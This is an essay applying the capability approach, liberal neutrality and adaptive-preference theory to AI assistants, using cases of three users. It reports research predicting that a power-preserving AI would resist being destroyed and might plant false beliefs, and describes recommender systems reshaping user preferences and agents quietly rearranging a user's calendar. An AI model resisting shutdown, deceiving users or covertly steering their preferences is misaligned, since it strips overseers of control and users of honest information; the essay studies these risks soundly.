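Raz also wanted everyone to have good options, so he and Nussbaum would agree about much of what Bea's government should do. They disagree about the reasons it may give for doing it. Nussbaum (2011), in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism*, reads Raz as basing political principles, including religious toleration, on two controversial doctrines: his ideal of autonomy and his pluralism about good lives.

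Many citizens can support toleration without believing either of Raz's doctrines. A Catholic who thinks there is one true faith can vote for other people's freedom of worship, but she can't agree that a life built on rejecting her faith is just as sound. Members of a strict religious community may think obedience is better than self-direction. If a government gave Raz's doctrines as its official reason for tolerating these people, it would declare them wrong about the things they care about most, even while it left them alone. Nussbaum thinks this fails to treat them with equal respect.

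It then matters whose views deserve this protection. Rawls limited it to "reasonable" doctrines, which he defined partly by intellectual standards. A reasonable doctrine is more or less consistent, includes a way to weigh values against each other and usually belongs to a tradition of thought. In the second half of the article, published in Spanish as Nussbaum (2017), *Liberalismo Perfeccionista y Liberalismo Político (Parte II)*, she objects that astrology would probably fail this test, and so would the Christian doctrine of the Trinity, which many Christian thinkers value because it humbles the intellect. She would drop the intellectual test and call a doctrine reasonable if reasonable citizens hold it, meaning citizens who offer others fair terms and keep to them. It isn't their place to check the logic of their neighbours' beliefs. Her definition also suits Ana better, since Ana has no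 worked-out philosophy of quiet evenings and shouldn't need one.

Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, replies that respect for persons has to take account of how well their views stand up to evidence and argument. If so, Rawls was right to include an intellectual test, and perfectionists can have an appealing account of respect. They can add that respect depends on how people are heard, not on who wins. A committee that listens to a member and then votes against her hasn't insulted her. Nussbaum would also let a government work against racist doctrines, even though some racists build their whole identity around them. If opposing someone's deepest convictions were always disrespectful, this policy would be disrespectful too.

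The comparison with a committee works best for decisions that somebody has to make. A government has to decide whether to fund a choir, and it can fund one without telling anyone that their faith is mistaken. It doesn't have to decide whether autonomous lives are better than obedient ones. Nussbaum seems right that it should avoid announcing an answer to that question, but her point doesn't count against many of Raz's actual policies.

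### An opportunity declined and one never offered

**Ana** is above all ten thresholds, and she spends her evenings mostly on affiliation and play, which are both on Nussbaum's list. She could become a manager and chooses not to, so she lacks no opportunity that anyone owes her. Her choice would stand even if the promotion were better for her. Sen distinguishes the freedom to pursue one's own wellbeing from agency freedom, which covers whatever else a person values. The standard example is someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice in dangerous places and is worse off for it. Ana's aims are less heroic, but Sen's distinction doesn't require heroic aims.

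**Bea**'s set contains no bundle with schooling or a paid job. As on Rawls's view, her contentment doesn't cancel her claim to those opportunities, and she would keep that claim even if she turned them down. Suppose a college and several employers offered her places and she went on keeping house as before. Her days would look the same, but she would now have alternatives, like a person who fasts rather than one who starves.

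Her claim is mainly on her government and neighbours. An assistant that writes her plan for next month takes no opportunity away from her. It could also mention an evening course, and London and Heidari count information as a resource. But if the last bus leaves at six, or the town shuns women who study, knowing about the course won't be enough for her to attend it.

A real opportunity is one that a person can take if he wants to. Nobody stops **Carl** from reading or going for a walk, so on paper his set is as large as Ana's. But if he decides to stop at eleven and regularly finds that he can't, an evening that ends at eleven may not be in his set. His self-control is a personal conversion factor, and the design of the app works against it much as a bad road works against a cyclist.

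It is hard to tell a man who can't stop from one who doesn't quite want to. London and Heidari separate a person's considered values from their "mundane preferences". Following a passing preference does no harm when someone is choosing a pencil to sign a form. When the choice matters and the preference conflicts with the person's considered values, they call following it a breakdown in agency. On their view, more video channels would benefit Carl only weakly, because they would give him new things to do without advancing any plan he cares about. That is plausible if his late-night wish reflects his considered values, but he may just be tired.

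Even then, London and Heidari would not let the assistant overrule Carl. They imagine two friends talking on a subway platform. One is distracted and boards the downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because his friend knows where he wants to go, he doesn't realize he is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does less harm than letting him ride would. Carl, however, knows he is watching videos, and the assistant has time to ask him about it.

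### Whose list is it?

Critics suspect that Nussbaum's list describes the life that educated liberals admire. It includes imagination, critical thought and planning one's own life, which universities like hers try to teach. Barclay argued in 2003 that a theory with such a list does not count as political liberalism. Sen and the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, among others, objected that the list leaves too little to democratic discussion.

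Nussbaum replies that the list is abstract, that each country should spell it out for itself and that it is always open to revision. Claassen argues that the democratic objection misunderstands the proposal, because a philosopher can put forward a list as one citizen among others, without claiming a philosopher-king's authority to impose it. Gabriel adds that measures based on capabilities have won some acceptance across cultures, although he cites Nussbaum herself for this.

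The list requires only that people have opportunities, so it makes no demands on Ana. This is what protects contented people most. Practical reason sounds a lot like Raz's autonomy, but a woman can use it once to enter a convent and then obey for the rest of her life. Nussbaum's requirement is still met as long as she could have done otherwise.

Under the list, parents may not keep their daughters out of school so that the girls never think of leaving, even if the parents are sincere. In that respect, the critics are right that the list expresses an ideal that people should be able to choose among ways of life. Anyone who thinks having that choice is itself corrupting will reject it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes a narrower standard, under which justice requires only the capabilities people need to escape oppressive relationships and take part in a democracy as equals. That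 standard is harder to mistake for a picture of the good life, and it would still entitle Bea to schooling.

Claassen's defence is also limited when a developer makes the list part of an AI's training objective. Citizens can argue with a philosopher's proposal and vote it down, but the people affected by a training objective can do this only if somebody has given them a way to.

### When the chance is not enough

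We don't let a seven-year-old decide whether to learn to read. People learn to read by practising, so what a child does now shapes her later characteristics, *c* in Sen's notation. To give the adult the capability to read, we have to insist on the child's functioning. Someone with advanced dementia can't decide whether to eat, and those around them have a duty to see that they are fed. Nussbaum accepts that some paternalism may be unavoidable or even desirable.

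This argument could be extended to adults. Because their skills fade too, an ambitious official might make Ana take a management course every year to keep that option open. But schooling gives a child an ability to choose that she doesn't yet have. Ana already has that ability and used it to choose her evenings, some of which the course would take up.

On health, London and Heidari accept that people may choose to fall short of some thresholds, but they don't leave everything to choice. They discuss a person who could take time off but works very long hours because the job is fulfilling, and they think respect for this person's plans counts against forcing them to rest. They also think a society can reasonably take steps against some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the conditions for justified paternalism hold.

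Practical reason is harder to separate from its use. A person who lets an AI make every plan for her formally keeps the opportunity to plan, but after ten years she may no longer be able to. Other threats to practical reason don't depend on whether people exercise it. *Measuring justice in machine learning* argues that opaque automated decisions can limit this capability, and that decisions people can't contest limit their control over their environment. A bank customer who doesn't know why a program rejected her can't plan around the reason, however much she wants to.

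A measurement problem may matter more for AI than either philosophical objection. Functionings are usually much easier to observe than capabilities. A data set can show that Bea has no job, but it probably won't show whether she could have had one. If developers wanted to promote capabilities but trained a system on functionings, the system could not distinguish Ana's refusal from Bea's exclusion, and it might push both women towards employment.

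### Capabilities as an alignment target

Gabriel considers aligning AI with wellbeing, understood partly through capabilities. He thinks this has "much to recommend it", because such an AI would not help people harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. But he calls it incomplete. Stealing may be in someone's interest even though they aren't entitled to do it, and aligning AI with wellbeing leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's.

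A proposal can use the word "capabilities" without being about opportunities. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, reports that psychologists and sociologists often describe flourishing as a network of "interlocking capabilities and conditions", including health, agency, virtue and social connection. Virtue is a trait rather than an opportunity that someone can decline. An AI that aimed at the whole network could therefore find fault with Ana even though no opportunity is closed to her.

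London and Heidari stay closer to Sen and Nussbaum. In their model, an AI system wrongs a person if it leaves her no bundle that keeps her above every threshold, or if it puts out of reach the lives that are best by her own considered values. To benefit her meaningfully, it must either improve her basic capabilities or help with her own plans. Writing Ana's note easily meets this standard. They say they offer the model as a common vocabulary for developers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to automate it.

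Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define an objective, inspired by Sen, that a machine could pursue without knowing or guessing what anybody wants. The AI considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates the probability that she would reach each one if she tried, reduced a little for delay. It then raises each figure to a power (they suggest squaring) and adds up the results. Squaring rewards reliability, so two certain goals give 1 + 1 = 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each give only 4 × ¼ = 1. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the total, so someone who can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has 3 bits.

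The next step combines different people's power in a way that favours those who have least. In the simplest case, where everyone's options are certain and the inequality-aversion parameter is 1, the AI tries to minimise the sum of 1/*k* across people, where *k* is the number of goals a person can reach. If Ana can reach eight goals and Bea two, giving Bea one more lowers the sum further than giving Ana one more.

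| Change | Ana's 1/*k* | Bea's 1/*k* | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Eight more goals for Ana | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Unlimited goals for Ana | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two more goals for Bea | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Two more goals for Bea would be worth more than anything the AI could do for Ana. A planner that added up squared achievement would probably have passed Bea over, so whether she gets help depends heavily on the choice of formula.

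Heitzig and Potham avoid a list like Nussbaum's partly because it is hard to compile and an AI would need a deep grasp of meaning to apply it. Their formula treats all goals alike, but someone still has to decide what counts as one goal. If the model treats forty brands of washing liquid as forty goals and an education as one, the AI has more reason to build Bea a supermarket than a school. They recognise that a poor choice of possible goals, or of the level of detail in the AI's model of the world, could mislead the system.

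The objective deals with Carl better than simply counting the options open to him would, because it models how people really behave, including their mistakes. If Carl would fail to stop even when he aimed to, that goal gets a low score and the AI has a reason to make stopping easier. Modeling mistakes also limits how many options the AI offers, since people choose badly from long menus, but the limit is high. In their model, the best menu for someone who picks what she wants from three items about 91% of the time has about 19 items. She would get what she wanted from that longer menu only about 53% of the time, and many people would rather have the menu of three.

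Ana would get her note, perhaps after the AI asked her a question. Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible, in case the person has made a mistake and because waiting keeps her choice open for longer. In one of their toy examples, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once more and then obeys. Being asked again about a note to a manager is a small nuisance. But Ana wants to decline the post permanently, and an AI built to preserve options always has a reason to prefer a note that keeps the post open to her. Someone taking religious vows would have the same problem.

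In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggested that an objective of this kind might be safer than one based directly on utility. The evidence so far consists of proofs and simplified cases, and some of the predictions are uncomfortable. The AI would usually let people pause it but would often prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave everybody less able to reach their goals. Under the formula, that deception could count as a gain in people's power. Nussbaum could object that people deceived about one another are less able to plan their own lives.

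## When contentment reflects a lack of options

Sen and Nussbaum can say what Bea is owed without deciding how much her present wishes should count. An assistant has to give those wishes some weight, because she has asked it for a plan based on them. Gabriel warns that preferences adapt to circumstances, so an AI that simply acts on them may be relying on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Bea's wishes may have adapted in this way, but she may also just like keeping house.

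### The fox and the grapes

Discussions of this problem usually start with *Sour grapes*, a 1982 essay by the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster. It is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping them from him, since he no longer wants them.

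Elster calls a preference adaptive if a lack of options has caused it without the person intending or noticing it. Constant frustration is hard to live with, and wanting less relieves it. The people who run Bea's town may benefit from her contentment, but on Elster's account they needn't have caused it.

Elster uses a missed promotion to distinguish adaptation from similar changes. Suppose a colleague of Ana's badly wanted the manager's post and didn't get it. If he tells himself that his bosses fear his ability, that is wishful thinking, because he has misread the situation but still wants the post. If he decides that the post was never worth having, he has adapted. He might instead set out to make good use of the free evenings his present job allows. Elster calls this character planning and associates it with the Stoics and Buddhists. People who do it usually raise their opinion of what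 they have, whereas people who adapt usually lower their opinion of what they can't have, often by more than they need to.

Someone who is merely resigned still wants what he wanted before. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a fox who leaves the vineyard hungry, knowing that the grapes are sweet. Enoch advises asking which options a preference compares. For example, a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent for music, she chooses philosophy over law, as she always would have. Her preference is adaptive only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music.

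The same question helps in cases of age and illness. A seventy-year-old runner with painful knees takes up walking. If she would run again if her knees were healthy, she has responded sensibly to the pain, and her contentment with walking is no reason for concern.

Elster also describes the opposite of sour grapes, in which people want things because they can't have them. Someone might prefer London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. So ambition can be as much a product of circumstances as contentment is, and a developer who looks for distortion only in contented people will miss it in ambitious ones.

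Adaptation and character planning both fit a person's wants to the available options, so it is harder to say why adaptation is worse. Elster stresses that adaptation happens unconsciously, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that people form most of their preferences that way, including the wish to eat or sleep. He locates the problem in covert influence, where a preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he admitted that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas a character planner can know exactly why his wants changed and still keep them.

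### Deprivation and basic flourishing

Elster's account doesn't fit Bea very well, because schooling was never open to her and so she may never have wanted it. Sen was more concerned with people like her, who have very little and learn to want little. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that someone hungry, ill and without shelter can still score high on happiness if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen only needs to show that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how they live, not that their wants have changed.

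Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, took up the problem for women. On her account, as Robeyns summarises it, people have adaptive preferences if they don't want items on her list of central capabilities and if injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. A woman denied schooling and property who says she wants neither would be an example. Serene Khader's definition of 2011 relies on a thinner standard. For her, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

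- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it in conditions that don't favour her basic flourishing.
- We don't think she would have formed it in conditions that do.

Khader limits the standard to *basic* flourishing because cultures agree more about it than about the good life as a whole. One of Enoch's examples, which goes back to reports by Khader, is a young woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Her preference seems to meet all three conditions. Bea's liking for housework doesn't, because cooking and visiting friends are compatible with basic flourishing. If Bea also doesn't care whether she ever learns to read, that indifference might meet the conditions.

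Bea's contentment may cover several preferences that deserve different treatment. She asked for a month like the last one, and she probably prefers it to a month of disruption. She hasn't said whether she prefers it to a nursing course she could actually attend. The assistant can write the plan without taking a view on that.

Even the woman who goes hungry may not have adapted. If her family would throw her out for eating her share, she may be choosing the least terrible option she has. Enoch says that taking that option away without changing her circumstances would add insult to injury. Khader lists three mistakes that outsiders make: they treat an external barrier as a state of mind, they overlook a trade-off the person is making, or they fail to recognise a form of flourishing from another culture or class. An ambitious developer could easily make the third mistake about Ana's evenings.

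Showing that a preference is adaptive also doesn't prove that it should be disregarded. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators claim otherwise. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many of these preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. After all, people who scale back their hopes often have hopes they can fulfil.

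### Disability and the outsider's mistake

Many disabled people say they like their lives and would not want to lose their disability. Others often explain this away as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that being disabled is a way of being different and not in itself a misfortune. She objects that such explanations can entrench prejudice.

Suppose a deaf woman says she is glad to be deaf. An outsider who assumes that deafness makes a life worse will conclude that she has adapted, and the more contented she sounds, the more thoroughly she will seem to have adapted. The outsider will then ignore her testimony, which is some of the best evidence against the assumption. Khader's definition doesn't prevent this, because someone still has to judge whether deafness is inconsistent with basic flourishing, which is what the woman and the outsider disagree about.

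Some evidence suggests that people can distinguish between coping with a condition and preferring to have it. Enoch cites research on patients with a colostomy, an operation that diverts waste from the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Patients with permanent colostomies report higher wellbeing than they had expected, and higher than patients whose colostomies are temporary. Yet they would still rather live without one, which suggests that their preference hasn't adapted along with their feelings. If we believe these patients when they say they would rather not have their condition, we need a good reason not to believe the deaf woman when she says she would rather stay deaf.

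Taking all contentment at face value would hide real mistreatment, and Barnes's objection doesn't require it. A wheelchair user may be happy to be disabled and may also have stopped minding that her building has no lift. We can accept what she says about her body and still think that her landlord should install a lift. A system that treated her contentment as a single score would have to accept her contentment with both her disability and the missing lift, or doubt both.

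### How far deprived people adapt

There is less evidence on this than the amount of philosophy about it suggests. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in Britain in a single week of that year. Burchardt found that people's aspirations depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did so.

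We would expect that pattern if deprived teenagers had learned to want less, but it would also appear if some of them wanted to stay and their families needed the wages. Burchardt considers such a systematic link unjust. It would be unjust under either explanation, but only the first involves adaptation. David Clark reviewed research on poorer countries and concluded that the evidence gives "only limited support" to the adaptation argument and is hard to interpret. Robeyns still thinks adaptation is real, partly because Khader documents groups of women who show it.

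*The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War, found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in branches where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may have adapted to them, while those with better prospects didn't need to. The study can't show which explanation is right.

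If Elster is right, we can't judge an attempt to widen Bea's options by whether she becomes more satisfied. She might take a course, discover what she has missed and be less content than before. Elster thinks this can still be an improvement, because the smallest loss of welfare can't always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. That seems right, but Bea would be the one to suffer the discontent, and the argument leaves open how much of it a gain in autonomy is worth.

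### Testing a preference

An assistant could use several tests to judge whether Bea had adapted to her lack of options. The simplest comes from Elster: if someone wants to do something and knows that she is free not to, her want isn't the result of having no alternative. Failing the test doesn't prove that she has adapted, because a woman who would have loved keeping house anywhere would still fail it in Bea's town, where she has no alternative.

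Enoch argues that adaptive preferences are not autonomous when injustice helped cause them, and that they then give others a weaker reason not to interfere. This explains why the young composer's change of heart is less troubling than the hungry wife's. But an assistant rarely knows what caused a preference. Enoch also draws political conclusions only tentatively, partly because people have an interest in having the final say over their own lives.

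A more demanding test is whether the preference survives information and experience. Elster would give more weight to the preference of someone who has tried both alternatives, but he notes that experience can change preferences through habit as well as learning. If Bea studied for a year and came to prefer it, either could be the reason. A preference based on learning would usually last after she went home, whereas one based on habit would reverse. A full test would therefore involve sending her to college and then home again, and asking her at each stage. Elster remarks that people brought up in the country every second year would be better informed about country life but would have less character.

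Bruckner judges a preference by the person's own appraisal of it. This test respects people more than the others do, but the appraisal may itself have adapted to their circumstances. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her appraisal of her wants looks more like the product of oppression than her dislike of washing dishes does.

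| Test | Ana | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they choose otherwise, and do they know it? | Yes, which rules out Elster's kind of adaptation | No, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof | Yes on paper, though he may find it hard to stop |
| Did injustice help to cause the preference? | No sign of it | It limited her options and may have shaped her wants | Probably not, but the app's design may have |
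| Does it survive information and experience? | Probably; a month as acting manager would be better evidence | Nobody can know until she has a real chance to try something else | Doubtful; two weeks without the app might show |
| Do they stand by it on reflection? | Yes | Perhaps, but her judgement may have adapted too | Not late at night |

Ana might accept a manager's job that left her evenings free if she were offered one. That would show that she is responding to a drawback, as the runner is, rather than having talked herself out of wanting the job. Carl has plenty of alternatives, so adaptation probably isn't the explanation in his case. His habit still might not reflect what he wants, and he can help answer that.

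### The cost of a wrong guess

None of these tests is reliable, and a developer who automated them would face a further problem. Suppose that 10% of contented users have adapted to deprivation, and that a detector is right about 80% of those who have and 80% of those who haven't. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. For 1,000 contented users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
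|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to deprivation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not adapted | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The detector flags 260 people, and 80 of them, or about 31%, are true cases. Most of the people it flags are like Ana, because people like her far outnumber the true cases. The detector would need to be 90% accurate in both groups for even half of the people it flags to be true cases.

A real detector would probably make its mistakes less evenly. Nobody has a large set of confirmed cases to train it on, so developers would have to rely on outsiders' judgements. If those outsiders assume that disabled people must be unhappy, the detector will learn to flag contented disabled people. Members of the public surveyed for *Adaptive Preferences* often attributed adaptive attitudes to a woman who endures domestic violence. Their answers are evidence of how readily people make such judgements, not of how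 often the judgements are correct.

How much these errors matter depends on what the assistant does next. It flags 180 people wrongly and 80 correctly, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. So acting on the flag does more good than harm only if it helps each person who has adapted more than 2.25 times as much as it harms each person who hasn't. Mentioning an evening course once can easily meet that standard, because a needless mention takes only a few seconds of someone's time. Secretly rewriting people's plans to push them towards paid work almost certainly fails it. That would seriously wrong the 180 and might not help the 80 much, because they would still face the same barriers.

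The assistant could also mention the course to all 1,000 people without using the detector. Nine in ten mentions would be needless, but the assistant would miss nobody and wouldn't have to decide whose contentment is genuine. Mentioning the course every week would be more like pressure than information. If Bea has no way to get home from the course, hearing about it may only frustrate her.

### When an AI helps to form the preference

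So far, Bea's town and Carl's app have shaped what people want, and the assistant has only had to interpret it. But an assistant that someone uses every day also shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes 2022 work by Micah Carroll and colleagues showing that recommender systems, which choose what to show people next, gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

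Carl's case shows how this could happen. Suppose he would rate an evening of videos at 6 and an evening of playing music with friends at 8. The app can supply only videos. If its developers train it to maximise his satisfaction over a year, it can score better by changing his tastes than by finding better videos, even if nobody at the company intends that. After a year he rates the videos at 9 and the music at 3, and he says in a survey that he is delighted. He now spends his evenings on the option he rates higher, but he has given up what he originally rated at 8 for what he originally rated at 6.

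Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should therefore cover how an AI changes people's preferences as well as how well it satisfies them. In their model, the state of the world and a person's preferences and beliefs change together, depending on what the AI does and how its designers set up the interaction. They propose several limits on that influence. One is reflective endorsement, which means that when the person looks back from the end of the period, she shouldn't strongly wish things had gone differently.

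Carl would pass that test, because the app gave him the preferences he has at the end. Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran want to limit manipulation and conflict between short-term wants and deeper values. But those limits require a separate standard for which changes are acceptable, and later approval can't provide one.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if the action is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would protect Carl's earlier preferences from his later ones. It would also rule out much ordinary help, since almost anything worth learning changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran expect that an AI following the rule would often do nothing.

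Recent evidence supports the worry about endorsement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over value judgements or personal decisions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received higher approval than average.

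Approval depended on whether users noticed the harm. Some users sent personal messages the AI had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and such conversations were rated well below average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above average, and most of those users expressed no regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. Still, a developer who treated approval as proof of benefit would have counted the users with false beliefs as successes.

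A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that an AI can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings so that some people got a warm, sociable version that sought a relationship and others got a more distant one.

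At first, people found the warm version 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet those who used the warm version were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points each. It had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. It may be more useful to ask Carl whether the same has happened with his videos than whether he approves of his evenings. If he enjoys them less than he did a year ago but finds it harder to stop watching, his behaviour has become a worse guide to what is good for him.

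Kirk and colleagues could identify the AI's influence because they assigned people to versions at random. A developer could also identify it by comparing users with similar people who had a different version or none. That would measure how much the AI had changed them, but not whether the change was acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing what caused them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts preferences that a system has induced with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Openness to revision is probably the easiest of these conditions to check from outside, for instance by seeing whether Carl can delete the app without losing his friends' messages.

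Ana's thanks would be weak evidence too, whether an assistant had spent six months talking her into the promotion or praising her quiet evenings.

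## Whether principles made for states apply to AI systems

Ana's sister could also spend six months trying to talk her into the promotion. Ana might find it tiresome, but few people would say her sister had no right to try. If a government spent as long urging clerks to be more ambitious, Rawls would object even if the government was right about ambition. Rawls, Raz and Nussbaum wrote mainly about governments, and an AI assistant is neither a government nor a sister.

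Theories about what states should do don't all apply equally well to AI systems. Nussbaum's thresholds set out what a government owes its citizens, and a software company has no comparable duty to provide things like schools. Raz wanted governments to promote good lives through measures such as museums and subsidies, which a parliament can vote on and newspapers can criticize. A company can retrain a model without any such vote. Neutrality is easier to apply, because a company needs no new powers to refrain from promoting a view of the good life.

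Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, roughly its main political and economic institutions, and his readers disagree about what that includes. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some count only institutions that can legally coerce people, which leaves out private companies. Others count institutions with a profound influence, which might include a large AI company.

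### Why an assistant might resemble a government

It is acceptable for a columnist to write that people like Ana are wasting their lives, partly because other columnists will disagree. But suppose ten million people a year ask the same AI assistant about a job offer, and its slight lean towards ambition changes one decision in a hundred. It would change 100,000 careers a year, all in the same direction. If there were a hundred equally popular assistants, each with a different lean, many of the effects would cancel out, but they may not with only three or four suppliers.

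Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, explains why this kind of power is unusual. Laws and languages shape everybody's options, but nobody can change them overnight or fit them to one person. A go-between like Iago in *Othello* adapts to each person but reaches only a few. The systems that now connect people online shape the options of billions of users and adapt to each one, and a single executive can change them for everyone. Lazar counts alignment itself as power over users, because training a model to refuse or redirect requests takes options away from them.

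This power can also be hard to notice. A government that wants people to obey a law has to tell them what it is, which lets them criticise it, or break it in public and invite others to join them. Lazar calls publicity and the chance to resist "accidental virtues" of law, because they are by-products of how law works. An assistant can influence people without the influence being made public. If Ana's note ends with the hope that the post will come up again, she will probably read that as politeness and not notice the influence.

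Assistants that act without being asked raise a further problem. Ana can simply ignore advice, but an agent that runs her inbox and calendar might put the manager's offer at the top, move Friday's dinner to make room for a leadership seminar and tell her afterwards. She can reverse each step, but only if she notices it and makes the effort. Lazar thinks such agents may come to mediate everything people do with digital technology. They would then be involved in friendship and romance, which liberal states mostly leave alone.

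### Power without coercion

An assistant can't fine Ana or send her to war, and Lazar accepts that state power has higher stakes for now. But he argues that power can need authority behind it even when it isn't coercive. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where people spend most of their time and whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, because the system won't carry out the attempt. The designers need no laws or penalties, but the inhabitants could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible.

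The story shows that power can need justifying even where nobody is coerced, but not that an assistant has that much power over Ana, who can type the note herself. *Digital Domination* (2025) relies on the republican idea of liberty, on which someone else's unchecked power over you makes you less free even if they never use it. By that standard, AI companies already limit their users' freedom. Lazar doubts that anyone could eliminate every possibility of interference, and instead considers how great the risk of wrongful interference is. On his approach, even imperfect outside checks on a company would make Ana freer.

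Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, list what must be true for the need to prevent coercion to justify letting the public choose an AI's values. Alignment must be able to coerce users, and the coercion must be illegitimate. A democratic procedure must be able to justify the coercion, and leaving the choice to experts must be unable to prevent it. One hopeful sentence in Ana's note probably doesn't coerce anyone, so the argument would fail at the first condition. The argument is stronger when an agent decides whether she ever sees the offer.

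Some arguments for neutrality don't depend on coercion. Rawls based his demand for shared reasons on the coercive power of a state that people can't easily leave, but his concern for self-respect also applies where there is no coercion. An assistant that treated quiet evenings as second-rate could wear down Ana's confidence without threatening her. Quong's objection that steering adults treats them as less than fully capable applies to companies as well as states. These arguments carry over to AI systems, but they have less force than the one from coercion, since they would also count against private individuals, such as an overbearing sister.

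Lazar also distinguishes governing people from influencing them. To govern is to settle, implement and, if necessary, enforce the norms of an institution or community. He counts software that blocks pirated films as governing, but targeted advertising as only influence. He thinks the need for authority is greatest when the powerful settle disputes between other people. By this distinction, an assistant that refused to write Ana's note would be governing her in a small way, but one that added a hopeful last line would be closer to an advertiser. The distinction is a reason not to hold private advice to the full standard for states, although Lazar adds that trivial effects on individuals can amount to a lot of power across millions of them.

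### Freedom to leave

If Ana dislikes her assistant, she can switch to another. Lazar gives three reasons why being able to switch doesn't give the assistant's maker authority over those who stay. First, other people's choices may affect her whichever assistant she uses. If her friends' assistants talk them into working longer hours, she loses her Friday dinners with them. Second, staying implies consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, so a choice between two bad rulers authorises neither. Third, "take it or leave it" is a poor way for equals to settle the terms of a shared life.

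The last reason matters more for shared rules than for private advice. The reason about alternatives depends on the market. If rival developers train their models on similar judgements from similar labellers, switching will change little. People also can't decide to leave over an influence they haven't noticed, and an assistant that holds ten years of Ana's letters is harder to give up than a newspaper. Freedom to leave therefore protects her much better from an assistant that nags than from one that influences her subtly.

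### Whether an assistant could be neutral

Even if developers ought to be neutral, Lazar thinks they will find it harder than lawmakers do. Lawmakers can leave people free to spend their evenings as they like simply by not legislating about it. Software does nothing until someone builds it, so its designers have far more to decide, and they can't permit an action without helping people do it. He adds that hands-off design online has tended to make the most extreme and emotive material the most prominent. He would settle for liberal pluralism, which preserves neutrality's underlying concern for liberty, equality and collective self-determination even where strict neutrality is unattainable.

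The point about the number of decisions clearly applies to assistants, because training has to favour some drafts of Ana's note over others. The point about helping is less convincing, because making a word processor doesn't mean endorsing every resignation letter that customers write with it. Neutrality of aim only rules out favouring a draft because the developers think ambition is better than ease. Developers can avoid doing that, although Ana may have no way to check that they have.

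Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects that how to respond to reasonable disagreement is itself an ethical question, so nobody can avoid taking a stand on ethical truth. Rawls would agree that treating people as free and equal is a moral commitment. But a developer can take a stand on how to treat people who disagree about the value of television without judging which of them is right.

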